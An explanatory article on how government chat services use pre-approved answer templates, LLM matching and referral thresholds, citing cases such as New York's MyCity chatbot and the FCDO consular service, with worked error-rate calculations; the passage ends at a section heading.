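# Pre-approved answer templates and human referral in government chat and triage services

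## Why do government chat services give wrong answers?

A pre-approved answer template is a reply that officials write and sign off before anyone asks a question. Some public bodies run chat and enquiry services using these templates. A large language model (LLM), a system trained on text to interpret and produce language by predicting what is likely to come next, identifies what a citizen is asking and selects the template that fits. The citizen receives that text unchanged, or with only fixed fields filled in. If no template fits, the service refers the question to a member of staff. A model can also help with triage, which means sorting enquiries by subject, urgency and the kind of help needed. The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office has used approved templates for consular enquiries, which come from British people who need help abroad.

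Restricting a service to pre-approved answers and human referral is a substantial limitation, since an LLM could write an answer to whatever the citizen asks. The main reason to accept it is that LLMs sometimes get the rules wrong when they write their own answers, and the wrong answers read just like correct ones.

### How a model comes to state a falsehood

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, an LLM processes a very large body of text and learns to estimate which words are likely to follow others. This process doesn't check whether sentences are true. Spelling, grammar and tone follow strong patterns, so the model almost always gets them right. Many facts follow no pattern, and on these the model can hallucinate, which means stating something false or unsupported as fact.

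Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a small example. They asked an openly available model for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Their explanation compares writing with an easier task, which is to look at a statement and judge whether it is valid. A model that writes has to make that judgment implicitly about every reply it might give, so mistakes in judging come out as mistakes in writing. For a pretrained model they prove the bound

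err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model's output is false, and err_IIV ("is it valid") is the same model's error rate when it is used to classify statements as valid or erroneous. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which the paper argues is small after pretraining. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is tiny, and no pattern in language helps the model tell them apart. The bound therefore forces a high error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

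Many administrative rules are probably like birthdays in that nobody can infer them from patterns in language. This year's minimum wage in a particular city is one example. A rule that hundreds of websites repeat will still be easier for a model to get right than an obscure one.

A second stage of training could in principle teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that it mostly fails to, because the tests developers use to compare models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits doubt. If the tests deducted nine points for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 90% sure. Training also discourages the model from expressing doubt because, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs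 at Scale* (2025), the people who rate its answers often prefer confident and fluent ones to hedged ones.

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 22,066 pairs of questions and answers built from GOV.UK, the UK government's website. The models rarely declined to answer, wrote at length and varied a lot in accuracy. Another LLM generated the questions and expected answers, and human annotators checked a sample of only 100, so the results are weak evidence of the models' exact accuracy. The questions come from pages that answer them, so answering readily is a fault only when the answer is wrong.

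How often an LLM hallucinates depends on how it is used. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no such errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models judge their own certainty reasonably well on multiple-choice and true/false items. Picking a reply from an approved list is more like answering a multiple-choice question than writing an essay, so there is some reason to hope that models do it more reliably, though services still have to test that.

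### Three kinds of error

Wrong answers from a public body come in several kinds, and the remedies differ.

Government chat services sometimes give made-up rules. The Markup's *NYC's AI chatbot tells businesses to break the law* (2024) reported that a chatbot New York City ran for businesses answered, "Yes, you can make your restaurant cash-free," and added that no city regulation required businesses to accept cash. The city had required shops to take cash since 2020.

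Sometimes an answer states a rule correctly but leaves out an exception. Suppose a New York parent asks whether a child above the age limit can get childcare assistance. Answering "no" would mislead the parent of a child with special needs, because the state approves exceptions for such children. City officials described these exceptions in a reply printed in the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025).

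An answer can also state a correct rule that doesn't apply to the person asking. For example, a patient in Glasgow who asks what a prescription costs may be told the charge for England, even though prescriptions are free in Scotland. Kalai and colleagues describe a similar problem, "latent context", in which a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an accurate answer about mobiles. Nobody can detect that mistake from the question and answer alone, and their theory doesn't cover it.

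Approved templates prevent a chat service from stating a rule that doesn't exist, provided that the officials who wrote them got the law right. A template can still leave out an exception or be sent to someone whose circumstances it doesn't fit.

### From stored replies to written ones

Fixed replies are older than LLMs. The designers of a scripted chatbot list the questions they expect, attach keywords or menu buttons to each, and store a reply. Such a bot can't make up a rule, but it can send a stored reply that doesn't answer the question (a wrong match). It also has nothing useful to offer when no correct reply is stored. A bot's coverage is the share of incoming questions for which it has a correct stored reply.

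The Canada Revenue Agency has run a chatbot called Charlie since 2020. According to CFJC Today (2025), it answers common and straightforward questions from "pre-determined scripts". When the federal Auditor General's office asked it six tax questions, Charlie answered two accurately, while publicly available AI tools answered five, according to the parliamentary record on openparliament.ca. iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025) also quotes Auditor General Karen Hogan as finding that its replies were brief and gave little context. Six questions is a very small test, but it shows that scripted answers can be inaccurate.

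Staff are not a reliable standard of comparison either. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada reported in *Canada Revenue Agency's contact centres* that when auditors phoned the same agency with general questions, its agents answered those about individual tax accurately only 17% of the time.

Once language models began to write the replies, citizens could ask in their own words and nearly always get a full answer on the right subject, but no official had read that answer before it went out. A wrong answer from a model usually gives no sign that it is wrong, whereas a scripted bot that fails tends to return an apology or an irrelevant paragraph, so the user knows to look elsewhere.

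### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 for people who run or want to open a business. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". In March 2024 Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small business services, told a panel that what happened to Air Canada "can't happen to government". A wrong answer about bereavement refunds from the airline's chatbot had led to a lawsuit.

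At the end of that month The Markup, a non-profit newsroom, and its local partner THE CITY published their tests. Besides the answer on cash, the bot had given answers that allowed employers to take a share of workers' tips and to change schedules without telling staff, landlords to turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and funeral homes to conceal their prices. Similar errors turned up in other languages. The answer on tips linked to a city page that didn't address the question, and it contradicted section 196-d of the state's Labor Law, as Boing Boing's *New York City's AI chatbot advises businesses to steal tips from workers* (2024) noted. Reporters chose these questions, so the tests show that serious errors were easy to find but not how common they were.

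Mayor Eric Adams kept the bot online and promised to fix it, conceding that it was "wrong in some areas", according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The city's first visible change was a more prominent warning, which called the bot a beta product and instructed users to check its answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. When reporters then asked the bot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Days later, it was still giving the minimum wage as $15 an hour, although the wage had risen to $16 at the start of the year, and still indicating that shops could refuse cash, as Lincoln Daily News reported in *New York City defends AI chatbot*.

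The city later improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the bot would take, which led it to turn away questions it should have answered. In 2025, auditors working for the Comptroller, the city's financial watchdog, found that these included questions about trash collection, business licences and cash assistance. The city's own analysis covered 48 questions within the bot's remit, and 23 had gone unanswered, including one about who the mayor was. The question "Any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" failed, but the same question with "5 year old kid" got a detailed reply. The auditors reasonably worried that this sensitivity to wording would most affect people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language.

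City officials claimed an accuracy above 95%. The auditors replied that the officials had divided by the wrong total, and that between 84.8% and 92.7% of questions were answered accurately in August 2025. The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. Of the 70 people who clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in July and August, 50 (71%) chose thumbs-down. The city instead reported that about 2.25% of all responses drew negative feedback, which is roughly 50 out of 2,200. Neither figure is a good measure of accuracy, because annoyed users may be more likely to click, and users who receive a plausible but false answer have no reason to.

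Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the bot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings, putting its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to an update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In October 2026 his administration proposed a rule that would require companies using automated customer service to disclose it, offer customers a person instead, and avoid systems that give irrelevant or incorrect information, as Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. Companies would also have to transfer customers quickly to a person when a chatbot can't meet a request, according to Gold (2026) in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*.

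### Why an official error costs more

A restaurant owner who follows a wrong answer about tips breaks the law on the city's advice. Other errors are harder to detect. Someone wrongly told that they don't qualify for a benefit may never apply, so there is no refused claim to appeal and no complaint to count. Majithia and colleagues call such harms "likely invisible" for this reason, and The Markup's reporters could not easily tell whether anyone had acted on MyCity's errors.

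People also have more reason to trust a government website than most other sources, and they extend that trust to text that no official wrote. The UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs GOV.UK, saw this when it tested GOV.UK Chat, an experimental chatbot that writes answers from the site's pages. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that some users in an early pilot underestimated or dismissed the risk of error because of the GOV.UK brand's credibility. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes later research in which some users thought answers could not be inaccurate because the information came from GOV.UK. Others believed that only their own mistakes in asking could cause an error, or that they would spot any inaccuracy themselves.

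GDS responded with a sequence of timed messages about the risks, which users had to acknowledge or ask to hear more about. Just under 80% of research participants then understood that the tool could give inaccurate information, a much higher share than in earlier tests, though GDS had put the question somewhat differently in those. About one in five still didn't understand this after seeing the messages, so a public body can't rely on warnings to make its users check what they read.

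Public bodies can instead change who or what produces the reply, and three designs are in use. In template matching, a model decides which approved template, if any, answers the question, and the service sends that text. In grounded generation, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system retrieves official text and a model writes a new answer from it. With staff-approved AI drafts, a form of human-in-the-loop design, a model writes a reply and an official reads it and decides whether to send it.

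## How does a service match a question to an approved answer?

Suppose a British woman in Lisbon types this into a consular enquiry form: "I'm Sarah Holt, passport 000123456. Someone stole my passport yesterday and I fly home on Friday. I'm also getting married here in June. What papers do I need?" Sarah, her question and the templates in this example are invented, but the FCDO does receive written enquiries about lost passports and marriages overseas, according to Apolitical's *Consular Digital Triage*, which reproduces a UK government description of the real service.

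In formal terms, template matching is a function f. If T = {t₁, …, tₙ} is the set of approved templates and r stands for a referral to staff, then for any question q the service returns

f(q) ∈ T ∪ {r}

A service with 300 templates has 301 possible outputs, and officials can read all of them before it opens. They couldn't do this for a model that writes its own replies, because the number of possible replies has no practical limit.

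If a question is out of scope, no approved template answers it correctly, and the service should refer the person to a human. The design does nothing to prevent a wrong match, because the service can choose any approved template, including the hundreds that don't answer the person's question.

### From enquiry to reply

The service first removes Sarah's name and passport number, because the LLM often runs on another company's computers. Software can find passport numbers, email addresses and phone numbers by their format, and a small language model can pick out names. Sykes (2025) says in *The future of Artificial Intelligence in government is trust-first or not at all* that the FCDO service also removes personal data. Sykes heads AI products at Caution Your Blast, which built the FCDO service.

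Some personal details determine the answer, though. If the software also deleted "Lisbon" and "Friday", no one could tell which rules applied or how urgent the problem was. In *Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US research organisation MITRE, Stanley and Lettie (2024) point out that a conversation may need the information the software removes. They recommend telling users about the removal and letting them resend the details.

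Next, the service splits the enquiry into separate questions. An LLM can rewrite it as "Someone stole my passport in Lisbon and I fly home on Friday. What should I do?" and "What papers do I need to get married in Portugal?" Each question has to make sense on its own, so the second says "in Portugal" instead of "here".

Skipping this step would be risky, because models that choose from a list tend to favor one item even when two are right. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested three "decision models", a new type of model that returns a probability for each item on a fixed list instead of writing text. One test question was whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin was older. Answering it required two passages from the list, one with each player's date of birth, but all three models put more than 90% of the probability on Rubin's passage. Across three datasets, the average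 gap between the most and least probable correct items was 55 to 74 percentage points.

Sending every template whose probability exceeds some threshold may not solve this. Munot also tested thresholds, and even the one that worked best in hindsight picked exactly the right set in only 34% to 64% of cases. Splitting the enquiry in two should help because the halves no longer compete for the same probability. That is an inference from Munot's results, which concern lists of tools, passages and legal articles, not citizens' enquiries.

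The service then searches its library for a few candidate templates for each half. The stolen passport might bring up "Get an emergency travel document" and "Renew a passport from abroad". For the wedding, suppose the library has "Getting married in Spain" and "Getting married in Italy" but nothing on Portugal. The model should choose the emergency travel document template for the passport question and no template for the wedding question.

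Before sending an answer, the service can show the user its interpretation of the question. Sykes describes how the FCDO service does this in plain English, because many users weren't sure they were asking the right question. Stanley and Lettie also recommend confirming the query, but warn that this adds a step to the conversation.

If the service asks Sarah to confirm a summary written by an LLM, she might read "You want to know how to get married in Portugal", agree, and then receive the template for Spain. She would have confirmed that the summary of her question was right, but not that the template matched it. If the service shows the template's own title instead, she will see "Getting married in Spain" and can reject it. An LLM's summary is also unapproved text on a government page, whereas officials wrote the title.

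Once Sarah confirms, the service sends the stored text on emergency travel documents and refers her wedding question to staff. If the text doesn't help, she can rephrase her question or ask for a person. Sykes reports that the FCDO service offers both options and lets people in distress or danger go straight to a person.

A service can also suggest questions it can answer. *Powering an AI Chatbot with Expert Sourcing to Support Credible Health Information Access* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2023) describes Jennifer, a chatbot that gave the public expert-approved answers about COVID-19 and suggested such questions whenever it was unsure. Suggestions help people who don't know the official term for their problem, but they would not help Sarah, because the right template for her wedding doesn't exist.

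### Classifiers, similarity search and LLMs

Developers have three main ways to make the match itself.

A trained intent classifier learns from past questions. ("Intent" is the field's word for what a person wants.) Someone labels each past question with the template that answers it, and training adjusts the model until the right template usually gets the highest score. Given a new question, the classifier produces a score sᵢ for each template and converts the scores to probabilities:

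p(tᵢ | q) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The classifier's probabilities always add up to 1, so it would divide the full probability among consular templates even for a question about dog grooming, unless the developers had added an "out of scope" label and trained the classifier to use it.

Similarity search needs no training on labelled questions. An embedding model converts a piece of text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The service stores a vector for each template, or for typical questions that the template answers. It then computes the vector of the new question and looks for the nearest stored one, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

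cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value close to 1 means that the vectors point in almost the same direction. *Marcel* (2025) describes a university chatbot that uses this method to find the closest of 36 frequently asked questions, which its developers chose with university staff. However, the closest match may not answer the question. "Getting married in Spain" and "Getting married in Portugal" differ by one word, and their vectors are likely to be close, but Sarah can use only one of them.

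In the third method, an LLM receives the question and a list of templates to choose from. *MAFA* (2025) includes such a prompt for labelling bank customers' questions. It instructs the model to work out what the customer wants, compare that with the question and answer in each of the bank's FAQs, score each FAQ for relevance from 0 to 100, and return the top five. Including the answers helps because an LLM given the full Spanish template may detect that it doesn't apply to Portugal.

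*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared the three methods on two public datasets. One covers 150 intents in ten subject areas, and 1,000 of its 5,500 test items are out-of-scope questions. The other contains flight enquiries, mostly of one type. The LLM was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and it had no training examples.

| Method | Correct, 150 intents | Correct, flight enquiries | Out-of-scope questions caught | What a new template requires |
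|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier (RoBERTa) | 89.1% | 95.9% | 58.1% | Labelled questions and retraining |
| Similarity search | 75.1% | 86.2% | Not reported | A new stored vector |
| LLM choosing from a list | 88.5% | 84.1% | 85.6% | A new entry in the list |

On the broad dataset, the classifier and the LLM were statistically tied overall. The LLM did worse on flight enquiries, partly because some of them combine two intents, such as a flight and its fare, and the LLM often returned a plausible combination that wasn't the standard one. This is another reason to split a two-part question before matching.

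The LLM's main advantage was on out-of-scope questions. It gave an ordinary label to about 14% of those in the test, compared with about 42% for the classifier, even though the classifier had been trained on out-of-scope examples.

Other researchers have found LLMs weaker at recognising out-of-scope questions. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) cites two studies from 2024 in which LLMs struggled to do this without extra training, and *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) calls the findings on LLMs and trained models contradictory. Some of the difference may come from newer models, and some from the list of intents, because an out-of-scope question is easier to spot when it is far from everything on the list. Sarah's question about her wedding in Portugal is close to two templates,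 and a result from a public dataset is weak evidence of how a model would treat it. A public body has to test with its own templates and its users' questions.

More basically, classifiers can't choose a template that didn't exist when they were trained. Rodrigues and Vas demonstrated this by training a classifier on 75 of the intents and testing it on the other 75. It scored 96.8% on the intents it had learned and 0% on the new ones. The LLM, which received only the relevant list each time, scored about 94% on both. After an earthquake or an airport closure, a consular service would want to use a new template the same day.

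The classifier took 2.4 milliseconds per question at no extra charge, while the LLM took a median of about a second and cost 25 cents per 1,000 questions. Neither difference should matter much to a service that replaces written replies, since the FCDO's earlier responses took up to several days, according to a government description reproduced by Apolitical.

Many designs use similarity search to shortlist templates and an LLM to choose one. This keeps the list short enough for the LLM to read each template in full, but the LLM can't choose the right template if the search left it out. If the shortlist contained the right template 97% of the time and the LLM then chose correctly 97% of the time, the combination would be right about 94% of the time.

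Overlapping templates cause problems for any of these methods. Munot gave the decision models lists of five identical copies of a correct item. Two of the models chose the first copy in 76% to 98% of their answers, although one of them showed little position bias when a list had a single correct tool. If two templates have nearly the same meaning, their order may decide which one a citizen gets. A model may also split its probability between the two, so that neither scores high enough to send and the service refers a question it could have answered.

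Adding a template can therefore interfere with existing ones. Whenever Jennifer's team added an answer, testers asked for it in several wordings and then checked that the existing answers still worked. Xiao and colleagues report that this took a lot of repetitive work because the library had grown to more than 10,000 question-answer pairs. One tester sometimes asked the same question twice by mistake.

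### Keeping the model on the list

A classifier can only return one of its labels, but an LLM writes text and may fail to follow an instruction to reply with only a template number. Developers have two ways to enforce that instruction.

Validation checks the model's reply after it is written. If the model returns "T305" and no such template exists, the software prompts it again, and can refer the question to a person after a second failure. Civitarese et al. (2024) recommend a check of this kind in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Recognizers for Activities of Daily Living*, a study in which LLMs had to name a person's everyday activity from a fixed set. The advanced models they used never gave an answer outside the set, but they warn that smaller models may.

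Constrained decoding prevents an LLM from producing an output that isn't permitted. An LLM writes in short pieces of text called tokens, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software sets the probability to zero for any token that can't lead to a permitted output. Suppose the permitted outputs are T12, T14, T31 and REFER, and each character is one token. The model has to start with T or R. After T it can write only 1 or 3, and after T3 it can write only 1.

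With either method, a user who tries to manipulate the model can at worst get the wrong approved template. David Gerouville-Farrell, who worked on the FCDO service, told Cavanaugh in *UK bets big on AI-driven diplomatic services* that "we traded off the generative aspect of the AI solution to remove risk", meaning the risk of both hallucinations and such attacks.

Constrained decoding can also turn a sensible refusal into a wrong match. A model given the question about the Portuguese wedding and only two templates, for Spain and Italy, might be about to write "None of these". If the developers forgot to include REFER among the permitted outputs, the software will block those words and the model will have to name Spain or Italy. Munot found a similar problem in decision models. When no item on a list was correct, two of the three models still chose one every time, with average confidence ranging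 from 49% to 87% depending on the model and the dataset.

Putting REFER on the list does not guarantee that the model will use it. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice problems that included options such as "None of the above". Two models, Gemma and Llama, mishandled that option in about 29% and 14% of their outputs, repeatedly recalculating to try to reach one of the listed numbers. These rates may not apply to matching consular enquiries, which involves no arithmetic, but developers should test whether their model also tries to make an option fit when none does.

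After the model returns "T14", ordinary software looks up that code and displays the text that officials approved. The model never handles the wording, so it cannot invent or drop a sentence.

The service can still choose the wrong answer. If Sarah receives "Renew a passport from abroad", every sentence she reads may be true, and she may start an application that takes weeks when she needs to travel on Friday. Rüdel and Leidner (2023), in *Control in Hybrid Chatbots*, consider such failures fairly mild. They argue that if all the answers come from a company's own documents, factual errors are unlikely or of minor consequence, and the typical worst case is an irrelevant reply. (Rüdel founded a company that sells such systems.) That is plausible when the irrelevance is obvious, for example when a question about a wedding brings up a page on lost luggage. But a page on passport renewal looks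 relevant to someone who has lost a passport, and they may trust it because it comes from the government.

### Templates with blanks, and templates that a model rewords

Writing a separate marriage template for every country is a lot of work, so officials might prefer a single one: "To get married in [country], you need [documents]. The fee is [amount]." Its safety depends on what fills the blanks.

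Jennifer used such templates for statistics. Every day, its software pulled case numbers from official sources such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and inserted them into prepared questions and answers. No language model produced the numbers. A consular service could do the same with a table of documents and fees for each country, which officials would approve row by row. This would increase the number of possible outputs, but the number would still be finite and officials could check them all.

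A model may still have to decide which row to use. Someone who writes that they are getting married "in Georgia" could mean the country or the American state, and the wrong reading would produce a fluent reply that lists the wrong documents. The service can reduce that risk by asking the user to pick the country from a menu.

Letting the model write the contents of a template's blank fully reintroduces generated text. An approved sentence could then contain an invented fee, and a reader would have no way to tell it from a checked one. The set of possible answers would also no longer be finite.

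TAO Daily's *Solving LLM Hallucinations in Conversational, Customer-Facing Use Cases*, an article by the technical lead of the commercial product Parlant, describes how the product chooses an approved answer. An LLM drafts a free-form reply, the software finds the approved template closest to that draft, and other tools fill in the variables. The customer never sees the draft. But if the draft contains a hallucination, such as a claim that a passenger can fly with a photocopy of her passport, the software will look for the template closest to that false claim.

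Some services also have a model reword the template for each user. Stanley and Lettie list translation and changes of style as possible uses. A reply in Welsh or a friendlier tone may make the text easier to use. However, no official has read the new wording, and small changes can alter a rule. For example, "You may be able to get a document within two days, unless you are under 16" could become "You can get a document within two days."

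Stanley and Lettie advise producing the variations in advance wherever possible, so that officials can approve those too. An LLM can draft ten versions of a template, and staff can reject the faulty ones and add the rest to the approved set, T. The drawback is that each rule change then requires updating all the versions.

*Marcel* is even further from the consular design. The university's system finds the closest FAQ and passes it to an LLM, which writes a reply grounded in that FAQ. The system therefore uses template matching only to choose the source.

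Rüdel and Leidner, and Stanley and Lettie, also discuss a mixed service, in which approved text covers the most important or risky questions and an LLM answers the rest. Stanley and Lettie caution that it may be hard to identify all the high-stakes questions in advance. A mixed service also uses generated answers for questions that have no approved text, whereas a template-only service would refer them to staff.

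### How many answers would be wrong?

An invented example with 1,000 questions shows how the errors add up. Suppose that approved templates cover 700 of them. The service answers 95% of the 700, which is 665, and picks the correct template for 96% of those. The other 300 questions are out of scope. The service should refer them all, but it answers 20% of them.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Referred to staff | Total |
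|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered questions | 638 | 27 | 35 | 700 |
| Out-of-scope questions | 0 | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| All questions | 638 | 87 | 275 | 1,000 |

The service sends 725 answers, and about 87 of them (12%) are wrong. Of these, 60 go to people whose questions have no correct template. Developers who tested the service only on questions that have a correct template would report that 96% of its answers were right, instead of the 88% that the public would experience.

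The share of questions that get an answer can't replace this calculation, because it includes wrong answers. In the invented service, that share is 72.5%. Xiao and colleagues report a similar figure for Jennifer, which answered 76% of the 2,982 questions people asked it, but that figure alone doesn't show how many people received the right text.

In general, let c be coverage, a the share of covered questions that the service answers, m the share of those answers that are correct, and w the share of out-of-scope questions that it wrongly answers. The proportion of wrong answers among all those sent is

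[c·a·(1 − m) + (1 − c)·w] / [c·a + (1 − c)·w]

Developers can use this to see which improvement would reduce wrong answers most. If better matching raised m from 96% to 98%, wrong answers in the example would fall from 12% to about 10%. Halving w, so that the service wrongly answered 10% of out-of-scope questions, would cut them to about 8%. Writing enough templates to cover 850 of the 1,000 questions would cut them to about 7%, provided that the new templates didn't make the old ones harder to match.

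Rodrigues and Vas's results on the 150-intent dataset can replace the invented error rates. With the same mix of 700 covered and 300 out-of-scope questions, those results imply that their trained classifier would send about 672 correct answers and 152 wrong ones, and refer about 176 questions to staff. The LLM would send about 624 correct answers and 94 wrong ones, and refer roughly 280 questions. With the LLM, 58 fewer people would get a wrong answer, but 48 fewer would get a correct one straight away. That is probably a good exchange for a consular service, as long as it has enough staff to handle the extra hundred or so referrals.

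## When should a question go to a member of staff?

If a service refers more questions, it sends fewer wrong answers, but more people have to wait and staff have more work. How many it should refer depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a referral. Chow (1957) worked out the basic rule for machines that read printed characters and can reject a character when the reading is too uncertain.

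### What a wrong answer costs

Let W be the cost of a wrong answer and R the cost of a referral, including staff time and the person's wait. Any unit will do if it is the same for both, and a correct answer costs nothing. If the chosen template has probability p of being right, answering costs (1 − p)W on average. Answering is therefore cheaper than referring when

(1 − p)W < R

which rearranges to

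p > 1 − R/W

A question should go to a member of staff when the probability that the service's answer is right is below 1 − R/W, where W is the loss from a wrong answer and R is the loss from a referral. If W = 20 and R = 2, the threshold is 0.90. Ten answers that are each 90% likely to be right will include one wrong answer on average, for a loss of 20, which is also the loss from ten referrals.

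| Situation (invented) | W | R | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine question, short queue | 20 | 2 | 0.90 |
| An error could strand someone abroad, short queue | 200 | 2 | 0.99 |
| Routine question, long queue | 20 | 6 | 0.70 |

When an error costs ten times as much, the service can tolerate only one wrong answer in a hundred instead of one in ten. When a longer queue triples the cost of a referral, the service should send answers that have almost a 30% chance of being wrong. Officials may reasonably refuse to do this, even though it follows from the costs. They could hire more staff, which would lower R and raise the confidence threshold again.

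The rule assumes that staff answer every referred question correctly, but Canadian auditors got some wrong answers from staff when they phoned the tax agency. If handling a referral costs h and staff get a share s of these questions wrong, then R = h + sW, and the threshold becomes 1 − s − h/W. A staff error rate of 5% would lower the thresholds for a short queue from 0.90 to 0.85 and from 0.99 to 0.94.

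A service also needs more than one threshold, because some errors do much more harm than others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection varies from case to case, and W can vary in the same way. Officials could mark each template as low or high risk, although the harm also depends on who receives it. Someone who asks about a delayed suitcase can ignore an irrelevant page on travel insurance, but if the suitcase held their insulin, they could lose several hours because of it.

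Officials may be unwilling to put a number on W. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that two other goals lead to the same kind of threshold rule. A service can set a maximum error rate and answer as many questions as possible within it, or it can fix the share of questions it will answer and make as few errors as possible. Fixing the share suits a service limited mainly by how many referrals staff can handle, a case that *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) also analyses.

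A service can stay under a maximum error rate while performing badly on hard questions, because easy questions bring down the average. Suppose the limit is 2%, and a service answers 900 questions with a 1% risk of error and 100 with a 6% risk. It will send about 15 wrong answers in 1,000, or 1.5%, and meet its target. If the 100 harder questions are about child custody, the people who most need correct answers face three times the error rate the limit was meant to allow.

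### Why a score of 0.90 may not mean 90%

Chow's rule requires the probability that an answer is right, but a model gives only a score. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. For example, about 90% of the answers scored 0.90 should be correct.

LLMs can state their confidence when asked, but they tend to overstate it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. In one test, the models predicted a person's age at death and gave the probability that their guess was within a given number of years. When the guess had to fall within one year, they gave an average probability of 34.2%, and the true figure was 9.6%.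 This is a problem for a referral system, because hard questions are the ones it most needs to refer.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including some newer ones, on 200 multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence adds about 0.90, while one given with 60% confidence adds 0.36. Someone who guessed at random among four options and stated 25% each time would score 0.1875 on average.

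Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, although it was one of Google's most recent models. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either around 25% or between 80% and 100%. A public body therefore can't assume that a new model will be well calibrated, especially if it picks a small one to save money.

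*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) points out that when a model states its confidence, the statement is itself generated text. The model has learned how people express confidence, which differs from how often they are right when they express it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models given a simple prompt state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. This matters to a public body that wants to run a small model on its own computers for privacy.

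*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to this signal. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes a way to train models to state their confidence more accurately. Neither is much help to a public body that rents a model through an online interface that doesn't let it retrain the model or inspect its internal activity.

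A service can instead ask the model the same question several times and count how often it picks the same template. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues use this agreement as a confidence signal in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), but note that it doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If the model misreads "Georgia" as the American state every time, it will keep picking the same wrong template.

Whatever the score is, developers have to compare it with real results. They take past questions that they didn't use to build the service, ask staff to mark the right template for each, and group the questions by the model's score. An invented set of 1,000 covered questions might look like this:

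| Model's score | Questions | Model chose the right template |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 500 | 97% |
| 0.90 to 0.94 | 200 | 84% |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 150 | 78% |
| Below 0.80 | 150 | 52% |

With W = 20 and R = 2, the service needs to be right more than 90% of the time, so it should answer only when the score is at least 0.95. A cutoff of 0.90 would also let through answers that are right only 84% of the time. With W = 200, the service needs to be right 99% of the time, and even the best group does not reach that, so every question with stakes this high should go to staff until the matching improves.

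This method only requires knowing whether the probability for each question is above or below the threshold, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows for Chow's rule. If the threshold is 0.80, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

One cutoff may still not suit every template. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that when the probabilities contain errors, Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off, and separate thresholds for different classes do better. A consular service might set a higher cutoff for its marriage templates, which are easy to confuse with one another, than for its template on lost luggage. But each extra cutoff needs its own test questions.

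Calibration can also go out of date. After a change in passport rules, people will ask different questions, and a score of 0.95 may no longer mean what it did. The service might not notice, because staff see only the questions it refers. Saketos and colleagues include this problem in their model, where nobody learns whether an answer was right unless the question goes to an expert. If the scores are too high for some kind of question, the system stops referring such questions and never gets the evidence that would correct the scores. Their algorithm therefore makes the most pessimistic assumption about each confidence level until experts have reviewed enough cases. More simply, a public body could have staff check a random sample of the answers that went out automatically.

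### Questions that no template answers

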